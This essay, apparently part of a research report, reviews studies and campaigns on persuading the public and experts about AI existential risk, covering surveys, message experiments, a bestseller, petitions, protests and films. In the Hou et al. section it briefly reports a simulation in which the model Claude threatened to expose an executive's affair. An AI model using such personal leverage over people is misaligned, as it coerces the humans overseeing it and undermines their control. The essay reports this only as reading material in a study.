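Many AI experts don't seem to have heard the arguments for AI risk. In the survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and 35% agreed that people can always turn a badly behaved AI off. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed with that claim, compared with 41% of the rest. Unfamiliarity with these ideas may cause doubt about the risk, but the results fit equally well with worried people reading more about safety. About a tenth of the sample were also safety researchers, who were both worried and familiar with the terms.

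The best test of whether explaining a mechanism changes minds comes from climate change. In *Climate Change Conceptual Change* (2016), Michael Ranney and Dav Clark of the University of California, Berkeley, reported seven studies. They first found that almost no Americans could explain how global warming works, whether or not they accepted it. The explanation is short. Sunlight arrives mostly as visible light, which passes easily through the air and warms the ground. The ground emits this energy as infrared light, which greenhouse gases absorb, so the energy escapes more slowly. Adding these gases slows its escape further, which warms the planet.

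Ranney and Clark gave participants this explanation in lessons of 2 to 45 minutes. One version was about 400 words long. Participants then understood the mechanism better and were more likely to accept that human-caused warming was real. Some of the gain remained weeks later. Conservatives and liberals both moved towards acceptance, with no sign of the split one would expect from Kahan's work.

Kahan had reason to doubt that knowledge would bring people together. In *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* (2015), he tested Americans on climate science in particular and still found that the best-informed liberals and conservatives disagreed most about whether people are warming the planet. High scorers on both sides could usually say what climate scientists believe, but they disagreed about whether to believe it themselves. Ranney and Clark replied that such surveys only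 show correlations, and that they could reveal little about the effect of understanding how warming works because so few people understood it.

Ranney and Clark have the better evidence of cause and effect because they supplied the knowledge themselves. But many of their participants were students or online volunteers, and demand effects may have inflated the gains. Jacob Rode and colleagues (2021) combined many American experiments in *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States*. They found that the average effect across all kinds of messages was small, and that support for policies was harder to shift than belief.

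Ranney and Clark also found that seven striking statistics, with no explanation of how warming works, raised acceptance, while misleading statistics lowered it. This makes it less certain that the mechanism was responsible for their other result. People respond to several kinds of relevant information, so a teacher who selects the facts has considerable influence over what people come to believe.

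The comparison with AI is also limited because physicists can measure in a laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light, but nobody has measured whether AI research will speed up as machines take it over. A student who understands the greenhouse effect therefore knows why the planet warms, while lessons on the intelligence explosion can teach only what would have to be true for it to happen.

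### What happens when people meet the arguments

At the Harvard book event on 11 March 2026, Soares spoke for 13 minutes, talked with Kestin for about 35 and took questions for another 13. Kestin raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand, such as whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. Of the 89 people whose before-and-after answers Kestin and Soares could match, 54 gave the same probability of catastrophe both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one. Respondents chose from seven ranges, most of them 15 or 20 percentage points wide, so the average rise of 6 points came from fairly large increases by a minority.

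Besides the newcomers, the 31 people with moderate prior knowledge also changed their estimates a lot, by 10 points on average. Before the event, estimates were similar at every level of familiarity, but afterwards people who had known less gave higher ones. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only in the second survey, though, so an impressive talk may have led some people to underrate what they had known before. There was also no comparison group, and 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left unimpressed, the matched sample overstates the effect.

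Katja Grace of AI Impacts and Nathan Young got a much weaker response from the general public in 2024. They surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds for AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read and rated one of eleven short arguments, then estimated the probability again. One argument, from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, is roughly that people will build AI systems that pursue goals, will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and will make the systems competent enough to achieve them.

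In the main round of about 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 points. If rises and falls were equally likely, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in fifteen.

In the first round, each argument appeared with counterarguments underneath. Of the 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. That is a lopsided result even for a sample this small, and it reversed when Grace and Young removed the counterarguments. They concluded that the counterarguments were responsible, which is likely, though they had not randomly assigned people to see them. This evidence suggests that teaching the objections alongside the arguments will raise concern less, and may even lower it.

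It is unclear how much the participants were weighing the arguments. One of the eleven was a decoy, which said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates but third from the top in how compelling people found it. The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners often use, did worst at raising estimates. A reader of the results suggested that it lowered participants' answers because it mentioned a 5% chance of extinction, below the 24% they had given on average. AI Impacts calls the survey small and scrappy, and it is better evidence of how noisy such answers are than of which argument works.

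AI experts were no easier to persuade. In the 2025 survey, a computer assigned each respondent one of four readings: the AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's warning about several new technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic forecast of superintelligence, or a WIRED news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents rated nine statements before and after reading. Reactions to Aschenbrenner's forecast and to the news article were similar, and no reading had a statistically significant effect.

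The random assignment is an advantage over Harvard, but the small sample is a weakness. Of 1,090 people invited, 111 responded and 87 got past the reading, which leaves about 22 for each text. Groups that small reliably reveal only a large difference. The written comments are still useful. One respondent complained of naive extrapolation from a graph, and another compared a reading with Kurzweil's habit of extending the trend in computer chips until it reaches the human brain. Both had understood that part of the case and rejected it, so more explanation of the same kind would probably not have helped.

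Giving superforecasters and AI experts months to debate, rather than a few minutes, did little to close the gap between their estimates of the risk from AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, and 80 experts, most of them specialists in threats to humanity. It offered money for persuasive arguments. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the institute's report on the tournament, found that by the end the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

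In 2023 the institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics worked together to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that after eight weeks the worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' had risen from 0.1% to 0.12%. Both sides thought an AI catastrophe quite possible over the next thousand years. They differed mostly about how quickly the world could change and how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs.

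Neither project had a comparison group that forecast without debating. The institute had also picked the 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, so one would expect them to be among the people least likely to be moved by an argument. The second project may still have succeeded as instruction, since the participants could say what they disagreed about and why.

The tournament's superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. In a follow-up that year, the institute found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. It also found that people who made better short-term forecasts were neither more nor less worried about extinction, so the results don't settle which side was right about that risk.

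The setting may matter as much as what people already know. The newcomers at Harvard had spent an hour in a room with a persuasive speaker, whereas the AI Impacts participants, mostly members of the public, read a short argument on a screen and hardly changed their views.

### Teaching or recruiting

Critics can object that a course like BlueDot's is advocacy presented as education, because the organisers think the danger is serious, they choose the texts, and the students finish by planning how to help. The objection applies equally to Singularity University, which promoted a more optimistic conclusion.

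A teacher who believes something can still teach it fairly. Most biology teachers, for example, believe in evolution. Her fairness depends on how she treats people who disagree. She should present the best counterarguments as carefully as the arguments, and test whether students can explain both, not how worried they are. A student who understands everything and concludes that the danger from AI is exaggerated should still be able to succeed in the course.

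BlueDot covers counterarguments moderately well. An edition of BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* from earlier in 2026 required students to read about why people disagree over when powerful AI will arrive. It also required an article on the common ground between *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that AI will spread slowly, like electricity. But "The implausibility of intelligence explosion" was optional. In that essay, the engineer François Chollet argues that science already improves its own tools, yet has needed ever more effort to keep up a steady pace. A busy student would have read the supporters' case for the explosion and skipped its best-known critic. The newer outline covers objections late in the fourth unit, after students have spent most of the course on the race and its dangers.

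BlueDot is weaker on testing. Self-marked questions can help a student learn, but an outsider can't use them to judge what she understood. A stricter test would be to have each student write the strongest case against her own view and let someone who holds that view mark it.

The course's main weakness is that it leaves students little room to disagree. The course page addresses people who already doubt that AI companies have a serious plan and who "want to change that". A student who decides in "Your assessment of the situation" that the alarm is overdone next reaches a unit on how to contribute. She could plan to work on something else, but the unit wasn't designed for students who reach her conclusion. The two-hour course has a similar slant. According to *The Future of AI Course*, students learn why really powerful AI could arrive this decade, but the listed aims don't include learning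 why it might not.

Jones's account is revealing because he was writing for colleagues who wanted to improve the course. He describes participants "failing to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks" as a common failure of BlueDot's. He puts this under motivation, though a teacher might say the same of students who couldn't follow the argument. Knowledge is a separate category, in which he thought participants did very well. Some of them may therefore have met a teacher's standard by understanding the material, without feeling what the organisers hoped they would feel.

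In fairness, BlueDot doesn't claim to be a neutral school. It calls itself a talent accelerator and says it wants to build a workforce. Medical schools also hope their students will join the profession, but nobody seriously disputes that disease exists, whereas beginners come to BlueDot to ask how dangerous transformative AI is. The course is open about its purpose as professional training, but it would need changes to be a model for teaching the public. BlueDot has already tried some of them elsewhere. An outline for its governance course, in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6*, includes an exercise called "Argue it out (with yourself)" and a unit on contested questions, including when, if ever, anyone should slow AI development.

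Barak's seminar gives some idea of what happens when recruiting is not the teacher's main aim. Harvard (2025) collected evaluations from 44 of the 65 students, who rated the course highly but left with different views. One wrote of having learned "not to fear the rapid growth of AI" and to be cautiously optimistic. Another was more determined to work in AI safety. A third was not very worried about AI and had no plans to change research interests, but still recommended the course. The harshest critic said that the course took the industry's own safety research "as gospel" and left too little time to challenge the guest speakers. The same student said that putting almost every class on YouTube kept people from saying anything too controversial.

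## Persuasive messages in experiments

Campaigners want to know which message will bring the most people to their conclusion, whereas a teacher can be satisfied with a seminar that leaves students disagreeing about AI, as Barak's did. Campaigners can vary four parts of a message: the claim (AI could escape human control), the frame (jobs, children, extinction), the intended emotion (usually fear or hope) and the proposed action (signing a petition, supporting a law).

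Researchers have tested messages about AI that differ in each of these ways, but they have rarely varied one while holding the others constant.

### Whether any message works

In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group, ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants ranked the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century, before and after reading a news article or watching a video about the danger from AI. The Observatory counted a participant's awareness as raised if they ranked AI higher the second time or added it to their list. This happened with 26% to 64% of participants, depending on the article or video, and the average was 40%.

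The scoring rule makes these figures hard to interpret because it leaves out changes in the other direction. The Observatory scored participants' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI in a similar way, counting a rise as an effect and a fall as no effect. Suppose 50 people answer twice without much thought, and the second time 15 happen to give a higher figure, 15 a lower one and 20 the same. The average may not have changed, yet the rule would count the video as having raised awareness in 30% of them. In the AI Impacts survey, where 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, the same rule would have given a success rate of 20%. Careless answers are a real problem in this research. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a post about the Observatory's later surveys, calls its method rough and mentions participants who contradict themselves or don't take every question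 seriously.

The average estimate is a better measure, because falls offset rises. It rose 6.8 points, from 13.5% to 20.3%, which is close to the rise at Harvard and about five times that in the AI Impacts survey. But the Observatory had no control group that watched something else. People who have just seen a video about AI and extinction will think of AI when they must name possible causes of extinction, whether or not the video convinced them. In a follow-up, *AI x risk in the news*, the Observatory also had participants give a rating from 0 to 10 before and after each item, which at least records falls as well as rises.

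Noah Wilson's pilot experiment used an even more generous scale. In it, 79% of participants said that reading about AI risk had made them more concerned. According to *Effective AI Outreach*, they could choose "less concerned", "no change" or one of three degrees of "more concerned", so someone answering at random would have had a 60% chance of reporting more concern. Twenty of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and relatives, and he had no control group.

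Wilson did vary the claim. Each participant read one of four texts: a statement that experts are worried, an argument that AI systems take their goals literally and have reasons to seek power, an analogy with an eight-year-old, or a story about people gradually losing control. On a scale from −1 to 3, the story scored highest, at 1.88, and the text about goals scored lowest, at 1.24. But each text had only 25 readers, and chance alone would produce differences this large about one time in six. The story also took the longest to read, so its higher score may be due more to the extra minute of reading than to the plot.

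### Effects against a comparison group

Persuasive messages still have effects in better-designed experiments. In May 2024, researchers at Georgia State University surveyed about 3,000 Americans. One group read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, a second read one on its risks, and a control group read only a short definition of AI. Compared with the control group, readers of the negative article scored 0.67 points lower on a seven-point scale of support for developing AI further, while readers of the positive article scored 0.24 points higher. The negative article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the positive one had no clear effect on it.

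These figures may be slightly too large or too small, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so this rule couldn't remove its inattentive members, and the group may have been less attentive than the readers who remained.

An article seems to persuade people more than a slogan does. In an earlier experiment by Bingaman and colleagues (2021), some participants read a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity. Of these, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who read no message.

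The Georgia State article was about health care, work, public safety and schools. It is good evidence that bad news about AI can change opinions of AI, but it doesn't show how people respond to reading about superintelligence.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came closer to testing this. They gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet with seven or eight pages of excerpts from three real publications: a paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper report on Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and Anthropic's account of a simulation in which its model Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair. They kept the 97 people who passed a reading test and compared their answers from before and after they read the packet.

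These readers became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and about how far testing can make AI safe. Hou and colleagues assessed the evidence with Bayes factors, which give how many times more likely the data are if views really changed than if they didn't. The factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. Hou and colleagues treat anything above 10 as strong evidence.

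The Doomsday packet was a side test, so Hou and colleagues did not compare its readers statistically with anyone else. But those readers can be roughly compared with the 718 people in the main experiment who read neutral packets about language models or recommendation systems and answered the same questions.

| Average change on a five-point scale | Doomsday readers | Readers of the four neutral packets |
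|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

On the first two questions, the gap between Doomsday readers and the rest is about half a point, larger than the before-and-after change alone.

The last row shows less worry about losing control after people read about catastrophe, probably because the questions changed. Beforehand, participants said whether they agreed with mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards they were given stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but it fell least among the Doomsday readers, so the reading may have made them more worried about control than they would have been otherwise. However, agreement fell only slightly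 more in one of the neutral groups.

The packet had no detectable effect on whether readers expected AI to replace doctors, teachers and other experts. Its readers thought worse of AI but did not, on the whole, expect it to become more capable. This result is useful for a campaign to make people wary of AI, but not for one to make them expect a singularity.

Critics often complain that writers make AI sound human, and some worry that this feeds public fear. Hou and colleagues tested such wording in their main experiment by writing two versions of each neutral packet. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made almost no difference to readers' opinions. Repeated exposure over years might still have an effect, but in a single sitting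 the content of a message seems to matter much more than such phrasing.

Many of these participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. One reader of the Observatory's results pointed out that Prolific's American users are unusually liberal and well educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues looked for the most appealing frame. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Respondents answered 15 questions, each asking them to pick the most and least compelling of four messages, and saw each message about three times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly.

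Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children second and those about existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The scores show only which messages people preferred over others. Extinction could come last whether respondents found all 18 messages gripping or all 18 dull. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to learn which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they didn't measure whether anyone did so or whether anyone's beliefs changed. Their focus groups give some reason to doubt that the preferred messages would lead to political action. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely saw a threat to their own job as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

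Three messages are also a small sample for judging a theme. One of the mental health messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", scored badly enough to lower the whole theme's average. Without it, the average would have been zero, meaning that people chose the remaining messages as best and worst about equally often. A better-written message about extinction might likewise have raised that theme's score, though perhaps not to the level of jobs.

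Trippenbach and colleagues explain the poor result partly through terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders of death by avoiding or rejecting them. The evidence they cite comes from other subjects, such as conversations about cancer care and the effect of advertisements. A simpler explanation is that respondents didn't believe AI would kill everyone. The message test can't distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies. A better account of how AI could cause extinction might persuade people who don't believe it, but people who avoid thoughts of death would not want to read it.

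The Doomsday readers finished several pages about catastrophe, passed a reading test and changed some of their opinions, so people do not always reject such material. But these readers were paid $16.50, and avoidance would be clearest among people who are free to stop reading. None of these experiments included such people.

A message about jobs may persuade people without making them aware of the singularity. Someone who hears that companies are replacing junior staff with chatbots may worry about AI, rank it higher among political problems and demand a law without expecting machines to surpass human intelligence. To raise awareness of the singularity, the message would also have to include a version of Good's argument, for instance that machines may soon do every job better than people, including the job of designing better machines. A poll that counts everyone worried about AI and jobs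 would not separate people who expect machines to surpass human intelligence from those who worry only about employment.

Trippenbach and colleagues accept this because they want political pressure. They think people who are worried about work or children will demand measures that also reduce the other risks from AI. This depends on the measures adopted. A law requiring outside inspection of powerful models might address both sets of concerns, but a government could also respond to fears about work with a retraining fund, which would do nothing about loss of control.

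The strategy may also be dishonest. In 2000, Yudkowsky proposed a rule that a simplified message must give the same risks and moral reasons as the full one. A campaigner who mainly fears extinction but talks only about jobs breaks that rule, even if every sentence about jobs is true. He could follow the rule by saying that he worries about both jobs and extinction.

### Fear and hope

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, tested three tones for warning about AI catastrophe on 1,200 Americans and posted her results on the Effective Altruism Forum. She randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful version covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to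 hope.

The fearful article raised people's assessment of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Among those who read the fearful article, 9% gave the highest rating of 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who gave the lowest rating was about a third of the control group's.

The results on policy were different. Johanna asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support compared with the control group. Average support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles could easily be due to chance. The fearful article raised support the most for a six-month pause in some AI development. People who felt more hope after reading were less likely to support a pause.

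Her analysis suggests why the hopeful article did so well on regulation. Its readers were more likely to think regulation would work, and they found the article more credible than the fearful one. A proposed action may therefore need to look effective, and frightening readers doesn't make it look effective. People who felt more afraid also supported regulation more, so an article that combined a serious risk with a believable remedy might do best. The mixed article was an attempt at this, but it did not clearly beat the others.

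Emotion may not have caused these differences. Johanna used one article for each tone, and the hopeful one contained information about remedies that the fearful one lacked. A dry list of the same remedies might have had the same effect. She also didn't randomly assign feelings, and people who already wanted regulation may have reacted to the article with more fear. She urges caution because it was her first study of this kind and she tested many things without firm hypotheses.

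Her results also count against a common warning to campaigners, that frightening people makes them fatalistic. Readers of the fearful article supported regulation and a pause more than the control group did, and said they were more likely to look for information and to start a conversation about the risks in the next six months. Readers of the hopeful article also said they were more likely to do these things. The effects were small, but if the fearful article had made its readers fatalistic, they should have supported regulation less than the control group and shown less interest in the subject, because people who think disaster is certain have no reason to support a law or learn more.

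This is only a partial test. Johanna didn't report asking whether readers felt that nothing could be done, and a fatalist can still tick "support" on a survey because it takes no effort. She measured what people intended to do, not what they did. Her fearful article also described catastrophe as possible. Readers could well react differently to a campaigner who says that disaster is nearly certain or, as MIRI wrote in 2024, that political efforts are very unlikely to save them. The study suggests only that moderately frightening articles don't usually cause fatalism straight away.

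### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics would object to these messages even if they worked, because they think talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* the same year that policy should be based on relevant research, and that too much work on AI comes from company laboratories or academics with industry funding. Some critics add that talk of extinction suits technology companies because it concerns what their products might do in future rather than what they do now.

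In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how headlines about AI affect the public. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in all, mostly Americans and some Britons. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ in subject but not in style. They also registered their hypotheses in advance, which stops researchers from changing them to fit the results.

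The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller amount in the third that could have been due to chance. These ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms.

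One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had seen the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, enough to expect three or four false positives at the usual 5% threshold. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of significance, with an adjusted P value of 0.051. When they repeated the question in the third experiment, with 4,800 participants, they found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, too small to distinguish from zero. The drop was therefore probably due to chance, though existential headlines might still distract some audiences or have that effect with some wording.

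The experiments also support Trippenbach and colleagues on what people find convincing. Participants thought AI much more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, even after reading about catastrophe. But they rated the impact of the two kinds of harm as roughly equal if they occurred. Someone who thinks the end of humanity would matter about as much as widespread misinformation probably either hasn't pictured the end of humanity very clearly or can't set aside their doubt that it will happen when answering a hypothetical question.

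Rating scales may miss some kinds of distraction because a participant can give every danger a high rating, while newspapers, research funders and legislators must divide limited space, money and time among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulation.

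*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines whether talk of existential risk has made politicians focus on the future, and whether such a focus would take anything away from the present. It finds the argument that such talk distracts from immediate problems largely unsupported, because attention to those problems has not fallen, and in some cases has grown, while people were also discussing extinction. This is reasonable evidence against a large effect, but it can't exclude a smaller one, since present harms might have received even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction.

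### How long persuasion lasts

None of these researchers asked their participants the same questions again weeks later. At Harvard, the audience answered the second survey the same evening. Kestin and Soares found that people who had known only a little about the subject gained the most confidence in their estimates, 0.8 points on a five-point scale. That confidence may help them hold on to a new belief for longer, or they may have felt sure only while the speaker was still in the room.

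The Existential Risk Observatory didn't measure duration either, but cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. Half is not very informative without a date. Suppose an effect fades at a steady rate and halves every $h$ weeks. After $t$ weeks, an effect that began at $E_0$ has shrunk to

$$E(t) = E_0 \times 2^{-t/h}$$

If the Observatory's rise of 6.8 points halved every week, 0.4 points would remain after four weeks, compared with about 6.4 if it halved every year. A survey taken straight after the video would show a rise of 6.8 points in both cases.

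Follow-up studies in politics suggest that the effects of persuasion can fade quickly or slowly. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, randomly varied when and how heavily a candidate for governor advertised in different parts of Texas. Daily telephone polls showed that the ads strongly affected how people planned to vote, but the effects soon disappeared. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, found that reading a single opinion article shifted people's views on its subject by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that much of the shift remained a month later.

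An article about AI resembles the opinion pieces more than the advertisements, because it gives reasons and covers an issue on which many readers have no settled view. This gives campaigners some reason for hope, but not enough to assume that the whole effect will last.

Research on climate change is less encouraging. Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022), in *Time and Skeptical Opinion Content Erode the Effects of Science Coverage on Climate Beliefs and Attitudes*, questioned the same Americans several times and randomly varied what they read in between. Science articles made people's beliefs about climate change more accurate at first, including among Republicans, but the gains faded, and reading a sceptical opinion article could also cancel them. People who read a warning about superintelligence will soon come across someone who calls it science fiction, so a realistic follow-up study would also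 give some of them a sceptical article before asking what they believe.

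## Books, films, campaigns and messengers

Researchers who test a warning about AI pay people to finish it and decide whether they also see a reply. Campaigners can't do either, so people scroll past their videos and opponents reply whenever they like. Campaigners also have to pay to reach an audience, and the people who stop to watch are often already interested. They can count how many people watched, bought or signed, but they rarely find out how many changed their minds.

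### The bestseller

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. In a newsletter, MIRI called the book its "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public about AI". Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems are "grown, not crafted", so engineers cannot choose their goals, and that a superintelligence made this way would kill everyone. They hoped to persuade enough readers and officials for governments to stop anyone from building one.

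MIRI (2025) reported in its December fundraising appeal that the book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list and that interviews with its authors drew millions of views. The book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. As early signs of success, MIRI's staff mentioned that friends and strangers seemed more aware of the danger, and that members of Congress had told them the book affected their thinking. Campaign staff are badly placed to judge this, because they mostly talk to people who have a reason to talk to them. MIRI thought it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. It wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments and formats work, as a supporter had urged it to do with pamphlets in 2013.

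*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), written a year after the book's publication, cites praise from the actress Whoopi Goldberg and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, and notes that a congressman, Brad Sherman, held the book up in the chambers of Congress. If people take their views from their own political side, as Kahan thinks, admirers on both sides make it harder to treat the subject as belonging to one party. But their admiration doesn't show what ordinary readers thought of the book.

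Critics responded quickly. The science writer Adam Becker reviewed the book harshly in *The Atlantic*. yomoyomo (2026), in *触媒としての人工知能*, a column for Japanese readers, summarises his objections that the idea of superintelligence is vague, that the authors equate brains and computers too easily, and that a machine that wants unlimited power and resources sounds like a Silicon Valley billionaire. yomoyomo, who was already sceptical, found the authors' reasoning possible and praised their effort to reach general readers, but still preferred the view that AI is a normal technology. Sales figures include such readers, so they don't measure how many people the book persuaded.

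People who share the authors' fears disagree about whether such bluntness helps. Moderates think caution keeps academics, companies and officials willing to listen, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested messages and would respond to a plain one. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out that each side thinks the position it sincerely holds is also better public relations. That belief is convenient for both sides. The experiments on tone can't settle the argument because none tested a claim that everyone will die.

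### Signatures, marches and briefings

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people have signed it, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry were among the first. Unlike the 2023 statement on extinction risk, it called for a specific government action.

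A signature shows that someone agreed with the statement and was willing to be counted as a supporter, but not whether they already agreed before seeing it. If 95,000 of 100,000 signers already wanted a ban, the statement could have changed the minds of at most 5,000 of them. It may still influence politicians by showing them that support exists and that they wouldn't be alone if they spoke up. The same reasoning applies to the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier".

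Marching takes more time than signing, and far fewer people do it. PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants an international pause in developing the most powerful systems. Its British branch drew more than 300 people to a protest in London in February 2026 and "hundreds" to another in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. That November another group, Stop The AI Race, asked the United States and China for a treaty against superintelligence. It announced rallies in about 20 cities, and around 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco (Enikos' *Stop The AI Race*). Some carried placards with the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

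Three hundred people are about one in 30,000 Londoners, so organisers must hope to reach many more through the news. They had some success abroad, where the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak and the Greek website Enikos covered the protest. Neither counted how many readers the protesters persuaded.

ControlAI, a British campaign group, concentrates on legislators. It explains the risks of AI to them in person and asks them to back binding rules for the most powerful systems. *The Guardian* reported that more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed such rules by December 2025. These endorsements are a better measure of persuasion than page views because they are public acts. But some of the legislators may have already agreed with ControlAI, and their support isn't evidence of what their constituents think.

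Most such groups are small. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) argues that they have received much less money than other work on AI safety and have little time left. Gates used to run one, and most of the groups in the article wrote their own descriptions, so their claims of success need checking. The groups' opponents have more to spend. In August 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that technology investors and executives were putting over $100 million into Leading the Future, a political fund to oppose strict regulation of AI. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in total that year.

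The journalist Garrison Lovely is donating his share of the royalties from *Obsolete* (2026) to Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that planned a national "Freeze AI" walkout for 20 October. The walkout's name recalls the Nuclear Freeze movement of the 1980s, which Lovely thinks holds lessons for today.

### Two films and what remained

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million people watched it. Immediately afterwards, ABC interviewed Secretary of State George Shultz, who defended the government's nuclear policy.

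*The Day After* seems to have affected feelings more than opinions on policy. *Before and After The Day After* (William Adams and colleagues, 1986) compared telephone interviews from before and after the broadcast and found little change in what Americans wanted done about nuclear weapons. *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television* (Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, 1985) found that the film affected how much people thought and knew about nuclear war more than which policies they favoured. Many Americans already feared nuclear war and had chosen a side on arms control. Fewer people have settled views on superintelligence, so a film about it might change more opinions, but viewers would also find it easier to dismiss as fiction.

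President Ronald Reagan saw the film in advance and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a whole class of missiles. People who want to make a film about AI like this story, and one powerful viewer could matter more than millions of others. But Reagan had other reasons to negotiate, including a new Soviet leader, and nobody knows what he would have done without the film.

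*An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), in which former vice president Al Gore explains global warming with slides, was closer to a lesson. It took about $24 million at American cinemas, or fewer than four million admissions at the average ticket price of the time, and its viewers had chosen to pay for a talk on the climate. Jessica Nolan's *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2010) found that viewers left knowing more about the causes of warming, more concerned and more willing to cut their own emissions. Her follow-up found that this willingness had not necessarily led to action.

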